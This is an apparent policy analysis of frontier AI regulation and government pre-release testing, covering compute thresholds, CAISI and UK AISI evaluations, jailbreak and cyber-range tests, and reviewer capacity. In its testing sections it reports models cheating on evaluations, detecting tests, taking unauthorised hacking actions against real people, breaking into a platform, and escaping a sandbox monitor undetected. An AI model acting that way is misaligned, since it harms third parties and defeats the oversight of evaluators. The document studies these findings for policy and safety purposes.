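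The sixfold figure is uncertain because Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. A fixed threshold would stay current if the lowest estimate were right, but would be out of date within months if the highest were. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the lowest estimate is wrong, at least for Anthropic.

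Much recent progress has also come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 total, along with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If Larkfield used 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, Heron's total would reach 8.6 × 10^25, still under the line. A further round of 2 × 10^25 for an updated version would take it over. This rule prevents a developer from staying under the line by splitting one large training effort into several small ones. It doesn't help with the changes that De Mooy points to, in which a final stage of training adds little to the count but greatly increases what a model can do.

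The bill also doesn't make clear whether a developer that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. If so, a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports as a frontier developer. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate rule for fine-tuned models. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version would have been covered only if the fine-tuning itself passed a compute threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million.

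### A threshold that can only go up

Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary for AI Security, a Commerce Department official, raise but not lower the compute threshold by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

There is a good argument for letting the official raise the line. *Training Compute Thresholds* found that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Chips are also getting cheaper, so a training run that only a few companies can afford in 2026 may be routine by 2029. A line that never moved would eventually cover many ordinary models. And because the official can only raise the line, small companies know that no agency can extend the law to them without a vote in Congress.

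But better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they make smaller training runs dangerous. The same section requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Suppose a review in 2028 found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon. The Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not act on it, and the law would not cover such models until Congress amended it.

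Other legislatures have made their rules easier to correct. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and designate individual models below the threshold as covered. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, but legislators still have to adopt them (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

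Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold in the United States. McCandlish said that the company had supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point, and that since June it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. In October, David Sacks objected to the 10^25 threshold in a bill that Anthropic had drafted, writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If compute keeps getting cheaper, he is right that a test based on compute alone would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The usual remedy is to add a test of the developer's size.

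### The size of the developer

The FRONTIER Act has two size tiers in addition to its compute test. To fall into either tier, a developer must meet both a revenue condition and a spending condition. The amounts include affiliated companies' revenue and spending and cover the previous 36 months.

| Category | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
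| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

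Company accounts are easy to check, and the tiers put the expensive duties on companies that can pay for them. But a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. If Larkfield had raised $12 billion from investors, spent all of it on Heron and sold almost nothing, it would not count as large, because its revenue would be under $50 million. A developer that gives its model's weights away could also fall below that threshold.

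The size tiers also don't make up for the limits of the compute test, because they apply only to developers that meet it. A company with $20 billion in revenue whose models all stayed under 10^26 would have no duties under the bill. If it had trained one model above that line, it would be a frontier developer, but its risk framework would have to cover only that model. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to meet either test rather than both, so that any very large developer's most capable model would be covered regardless of its training compute.

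According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would apply to systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. A system offered to others would be covered only if its operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

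A cost test depends implicitly on the price of chips. Assume that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour. Training Heron would then take 25 million chip-hours and cost $75 million, so the bill would not apply. At half the rental price, a run would have to reach almost 10^26 operations before it cost $100 million. The test would therefore loosen as computing got cheaper, while better algorithms got more capability from each operation. The revenue test, read literally, leaves out a new system on the day it launches, because that system has no sales from the previous year. That may not matter much for a bill about shutting down systems already in wide use, but it would make the test a poor trigger for a review before release.

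### Measured capability

Under Executive Order 14409, whether a model qualifies depends only on how it does on the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, not on compute or company size. Even a small model would qualify if it were very good at hacking.

Recent figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show why a direct test of ability is attractive. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. He meant the limits to pace AI development, but a legislator could equally use them to trigger a review. Kaplan replied that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports from his article that GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored worse on a combined index of capability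 (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their losses hard to compare.

One drawback of capability tests is that their results come late. Larkfield can work out Heron's training compute a year ahead, but it can't learn how well Heron hacks until it has a model to test. A low score may also reflect weak testing rather than a harmless model. This problem is getting worse in at least one important area. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

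A trigger based only on hacking leaves out other dangers. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The June order would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen if the model's hacking skills fell below the threshold.

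The omission may matter less for deciding which models to cover, because abilities tend to rise together. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number predicted most benchmark results fairly well, so the general-purpose models that are best at hacking will often be among the best at biology too. But in the same data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A company that specialised in biology could produce a model with a larger gap between abilities. The omission matters more once a model is covered, because a framework about cyber risks gives officials no reason to look for other risks.

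The threshold's secrecy is a separate problem. De Mooy would solve it as the encryption export controls did, by making the threshold public and keeping the tests classified. Officials would state which kinds of ability lead to a designation, how strong the evidence must be and how the NSA Director decides. They would also publish a simple screen, based on compute or capability, and update it as the technology changed. De Mooy says the rules should be clear enough for a developer to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review.

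The comparison with export controls works well for the compute screen, because Larkfield can count its computing operations as reliably as anyone can count the bits in an encryption key. It works less well for hacking ability, which has no agreed unit. Officials could publish a description such as "breaks into a defended company network without human help", but whether Heron does so depends on the network, the time allowed and the tools that testers give it. Larkfield would need to see at least a sample of the test to make a useful prediction. Publishing a sample would do the government little harm if it kept the real tasks secret, though a company might then train its model to score just below the threshold.

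### Open-weight models

The White House framework does not apply to open-weight models, according to three people who spoke anonymously to Politico. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework concentrates on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models cost less than these products and are not yet as capable. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how the exemption is worded or whether it has exceptions.

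An exemption for open models makes a difference only for powerful ones, since an open model with modest hacking skills would fall below the NSA's threshold anyway. Review before release matters most for these powerful models, because the developer cannot recall them and anyone who downloads one can train away its safeguards.

Supporters of the exemption can argue that open models lag behind closed ones. Many of the strongest open models come from China, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI six to seven months behind American AI. If the government has already reviewed a closed model with the same abilities, banks and utilities have had half a year to fix the weaknesses the open model can find. A Chinese company would also be unlikely to give the NSA a model to review, and applying the framework only to American open models would disadvantage their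 developers.

The argument for the reported exemption depends on open models lagging behind the best closed ones. If an American company released the weights of a model that matched the best closed ones, the exemption would still apply, but defenders would have had no warning. A rule based on ability would handle this case better, because it would exempt an open model only when it adds nothing to what reviewed models can already do.

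The FRONTIER Act makes no exception for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to copy or modify, and the Act lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new risk assessment and a new public report. If Larkfield first sold access to Heron and later published its weights, it would have to assess the risks again. But the duty depends on the 10^26 compute threshold, so an open model trained efficiently enough to stay below it could be exempt.

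### Models that stay inside the company

A review before release cannot cover a model that the developer never releases, and companies now use such models for important work. Anthropic's charts of 4 December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) puts the November model well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent in the summer on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent.

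The main worry is that internal models speed up the development of their successors, possibly until people can no longer check the work. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The estimate is rough, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The faster pace is easier to see when internal models are included, so a government that looked only at releases could underestimate it.

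Internal models can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began in an internal test of hacking ability and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10^26 line for this.

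Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but their bill might not have covered the breach either. Broadband Breakfast explains that the bill applies to systems a company offers to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. Executive Order 14409 has a similar gap, because its 30-day window would never begin if Larkfield kept Heron for its own engineers and planned no release.

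The FRONTIER Act covers internal use. A company would become a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the Act's threshold, and it would have to report "loss of control" of the model within 72 hours, whether or not customers have access. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the IVO that assesses a very large developer would have to examine those risks too. Three months is a long interval, since Anthropic's charts show two new internal models in consecutive months.

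More recent proposals would start reviews earlier. In November, experts advising Governor Newsom recommended independent testing during training and development as well as deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

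InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a highly capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would give reviewers a fixed period to examine a model that may never go on sale. It would also require a legal definition of when training ends, which is hard to write when developers keep adding rounds of reinforcement learning. Anthropic plans to first try a 14-day wait itself.

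## What reviewers receive and what they test

How much a review reveals depends on which version of the model the reviewers get, how long they have it and what they try. Suppose Larkfield has signed an agreement with CAISI and offers Heron for testing in January. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified facilities. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025.

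### Forms of access

Larkfield could give the reviewers anything from a customer account to a full copy of the model.

| What Larkfield provides | What reviewers can examine | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product treats an ordinary customer | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version with safeguards reduced | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How well the safeguards on the released product hold |
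| Reasoning text, logs and company test records | How the model reached a result, and whether it cheated | Reasoning the model did not write down; tests the company never ran |
| The weights | The model's internal activity and the effect of further training | Protections that run only on Larkfield's servers |

NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Developers train some safeguards into the model, while others, such as classifiers, are separate programs that run alongside it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American ones. CAISI measured what the American models could do with the separate programs switched off but the trained refusals intact, and it tested their safeguards on the public versions. A reviewer with only the public version of Heron could not easily tell whether it failed a hacking task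 because it lacked the skill or because a filter stopped it.

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two scores published by the developer, Z.ai, to check that it had set the model up correctly. A reviewer with its own copy can run as many tests as it likes without showing the developer the questions. But CAISI warns that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

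Officials can learn things from company records that no outside test can measure. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of UK AISI wrote to the prime minister about AI systems that do AI research, drawing partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. By August, Claude models were doing most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Inc. Russia. UK AISI could not have learned this by testing a model, but it had to rely largely on the companies' own estimates.

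### A hacking test: Zero Energy

Zero Energy is UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Zero Energy has stronger defences and, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no deliberately planted route to compromise.

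The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Each model had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems without human help. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

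GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The five-hour figure in several headlines is the time of the fastest run.

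Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, but no login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold than of whether they can get one. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it. UK AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. Help Net Security adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' systems. UK AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking.

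Other conditions may have held the models back. UK AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

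The comparison between models is the most reliable part of the result, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start. The label "hardened" is less reliable because each tester defines it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the same model got a perfect score on simulated network attacks but never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or UK AISI's setup error may explain the different results. An official who saw only one of the two reports could reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

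### A safeguard test: GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how a government body tests safeguards. CAISI published the test design in unusual detail, although it assessed the model after the Beijing company Z.ai had released it on 16 June 2026.

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then repeated them using whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked best against that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. CAISI also gave the model ten longer tasks, each requiring it to develop an attack on a known software flaw over as many as 300 messages. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. A reviewer who had run only the 30 requests would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

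The biology test measured how often models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The results show that GLM-5.2's developer had placed fewer restrictions on such answers than the American developers had. They don't show whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon, because CAISI did not check their accuracy.

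UK AISI has also measured how long it takes experts to defeat a safeguard. By December 2025, it had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. A pass/fail test would not have shown that improvement, since both models failed.

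CAISI also combines scores from many tests, so that it can compare models that have not all taken the same ones. It assumes that each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. If a model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points higher should solve about 91 per cent of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months earlier.

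A combined score is a convenient way for officials to see how far one model trails another, but it hides differences between skills. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57.2 per cent to 40.7 on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but GPT-5.5 led by 70.5 to 65.6 on a set of hacking puzzles. If a threshold were based on only one of these tests, the choice of test could decide which model was covered.

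### What a result can prove

A clean test record cannot rule out later failures, but statistics can put a limit on how often they will happen. Suppose reviewers send Heron 100 forbidden requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence comes from setting that chance to 5 per cent:

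(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 tries, *p* is about 3 per cent. If Heron received 10,000 such requests a month, as many as 300 could get through. To bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent, reviewers would need about 3,000 tries without a failure. The same formula works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins out of 12 imply that its true success rate on Zero Energy, under those conditions, was at least 78 per cent.

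This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and resemble the requests the model will get in use. A hundred rewordings of one question may all set off the same filter, which makes them little better than one try. Attackers also keep looking for a request that works rather than choosing requests at random. CAISI therefore recommends repeated attempts and tests that adapt to each model. It found that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent with emails and documents. When an automated system developed new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

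Reviewers can also underestimate a model by testing it badly. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limits on how much computation agents could use increased their scores and changed how progress looked. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A government that gets Heron without advice from Larkfield's engineers may therefore underestimate the model because its reviewers are inexperienced with it.

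Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. CAISI examined logs from a public set of 40 hacking tasks and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. These cases would have counted as successful hacks in the final scores, so reviewers need the logs as well.

### Models that suspect a test

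A test of behaviour is useful only if the model would act the same way outside the test. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the human operators. A model that can do this can often tell that it is being tested.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, provides newer evidence. In 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Neither finding shows by itself that the models behaved differently as a result.

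Anthropic's own audit comes closer to showing an effect. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts they linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure for three earlier Claude models was 32 to 36 per cent. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

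A model can behave worse when it thinks someone is testing it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking evaluation with internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The article reports that the actions caused no real-world harm, though Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that they affected real people and organisations.

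Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. The July incident supports this recommendation, since the model's belief that it was in a simulation did not protect the people it targeted.

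Reviewers can read a model's reasoning text to see whether the model suspects it is being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

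UK AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alert in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

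For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI interviewed 25 experts from companies, governments, charities and universities. They disagreed on whether a model's conduct in scenarios designed to draw out misbehaviour is meaningful evidence of what it will do after release. Tests of ability give firmer evidence, because a model that suspects it is being tested can hide a skill but cannot fake one it lacks unless it cheats.

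### What 30 days allows

After the tests, the reviewers tell Larkfield what they found, and the company decides what to change. The UK government says developers use UK AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. One public example is the repair of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which CAISI tested, although the repair came after the model's release.

Any repair takes up part of the review period, because reviewers have to test the new version too. If Larkfield adds a filter to Heron, reviewers can repeat just the safeguard tests. If it retrains the model, the earlier results on hacking and biology may no longer hold. Ordinary improvements can also change test results. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for an earlier one, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance alone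 would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also solved a range based on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had solved it.

Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days, which is long enough to run existing tests. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed would take about eight days one after another, or less than a day if UK AISI ran them all at once. But designing, building and securing the range took five months. If Heron has an unexpected skill, reviewers will probably not have a good test for it in that time.

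Analysis and writing also take time. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, but it includes a company valuation from 17 July, so the published text took at least 31 days. CAISI had the weights from the first day and used mostly existing tests. A private report to a developer could be shorter and quicker. Tests of strong safeguards are harder to speed up because they depend on how long skilled people need to find a weakness.

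The tests can also go wrong. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring, reassessed the tests' design, and said on 1 October that it could resume most of its work. A 30-day review in September would have ended before those tests restarted. The new controls also make the tests less realistic. UK AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and it ran Zero Energy without any.

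### Changes after release

Heron will change after the reviewers see it. Larkfield might connect it to a web browser in April, and customers might build software that lets it work for days at a time. Both changes could increase what Heron can do without altering its weights.

Further training can undo safeguards. UK AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. This worked well at first, but did not necessarily hold up after fine-tuning on new data. CAISI likewise describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model, because its weights are public.

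Companies also adjust the protections around a hosted model. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Reviewers can confirm the settings in place when they test, but the company could tighten or loosen them the following week.

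Reviewers who test only one copy of a model would have little evidence about what several copies might do together. Fifty copies of Heron that divide a task among themselves could finish work that one copy would abandon, or pass on mistakes that no copy would make alone. UK AISI counts communication between AI systems as something to oversee separately from their actions, written reasoning and internal activity.

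CAISI's agreements allow it to test models again after release, which solves part of this problem. But reviewers need to know when to retest. Larkfield could agree to tell them whenever it gave Heron a major new tool, allowed customers to fine-tune it or sold it as a team of agents. The reviewers could then repeat only the tests that the change might affect.

### The case for early warning

A government can learn something useful from testing a model without certifying it as safe. A single success in a test can show defenders that an attack has become possible. In response to the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they could not protect them.

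The warning gives defenders time before the same abilities become available without safeguards. UK AISI says open-weight models could match these hacking abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. In 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so each warning now gives defenders less time.

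A false alarm would do relatively little harm, because nearly everything the NCSC recommended is good practice anyway. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of the advice was new. This also weakens the argument, since organisations that ignored the advice before may ignore it again. A hospital with one technician cannot repair every flaw within hours, regardless of the test results.

UK AISI published the Zero Energy result on 1 December, after OpenAI had released both models to the public with safeguards. For a bank or a water company to repair its systems before a model launches, reviewers have to warn it privately some weeks ahead.

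## Who does the testing and what expertise it takes

Larkfield could have Heron tested by government employees, a government-funded research centre, a private verifier with a government licence, or an evaluator that Larkfield chooses itself. All four might run the same tests, but they differ in who chooses them, who pays them and who can drop them after an unwelcome report.

| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays | Example |
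|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | The government | Taxpayers | CAISI, UK AISI, the EU AI Office |
| Federally funded research centre | The agency that sponsors it | Taxpayers | A proposed change to the review under Executive Order 14409 |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from among the licence holders | Presumably the developer; the bill does not say | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
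| Evaluator hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | Auditors under the White House accord; Anthropic's draft bill |

### How much government staff can handle

Suppose five developers each release six models a year and every model gets a 30-day review. That makes 5 × 6 × 30 = 900 review-days a year, so an agency would have about 2.5 reviews (900 / 365) under way on average. But launches are not evenly spaced. If they fell at random, the number of reviews under way would follow a Poisson distribution, and the agency would face five or more at once on about one day in ten.

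If each review occupies twelve people full time, the average load takes 30 people, and five simultaneous reviews take 60. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. Thirty employees would therefore cost $10.5 million a year, slightly more than Congress gave CAISI for all its work in fiscal 2026.

CAISI's appropriation was $10 million. The center, which this autumn officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the appropriation at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding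 and more than three times its staff. By either comparison, UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT, the British technology department, so it could probably do the testing in the example and still design new tests. In October the government promised it a further £120 million, The Straits Times reports in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer notes that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately or in classified form, but the gap is consistent with the two bodies' budgets.

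American politicians broadly agree that CAISI needs more money, though not on how much. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked the centre to do. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does.

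The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three but a small team to use them. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. An AI researcher quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* thinks supervising the most powerful models will take more than 150. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a similar figure from the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 by 2030.

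A team of that size has to rely on other people's tests. The AI Office first used its new investigatory powers on 29 August, and its questions to model developers covered independent external evaluations of their models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which first met this summer.

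Government staff depend on politicians, even though their income doesn't come from a developer. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

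Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could soften or bury CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others expect CAISI to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being close to the president. Britain's experience gives this second view some support, since UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute appears to have more influence in government than CAISI does. But UK AISI still publishes many of its results, so outsiders might notice if ministers began to interfere, whereas CAISI has moved closer to the president while publishing less.

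### The research-centre proposal

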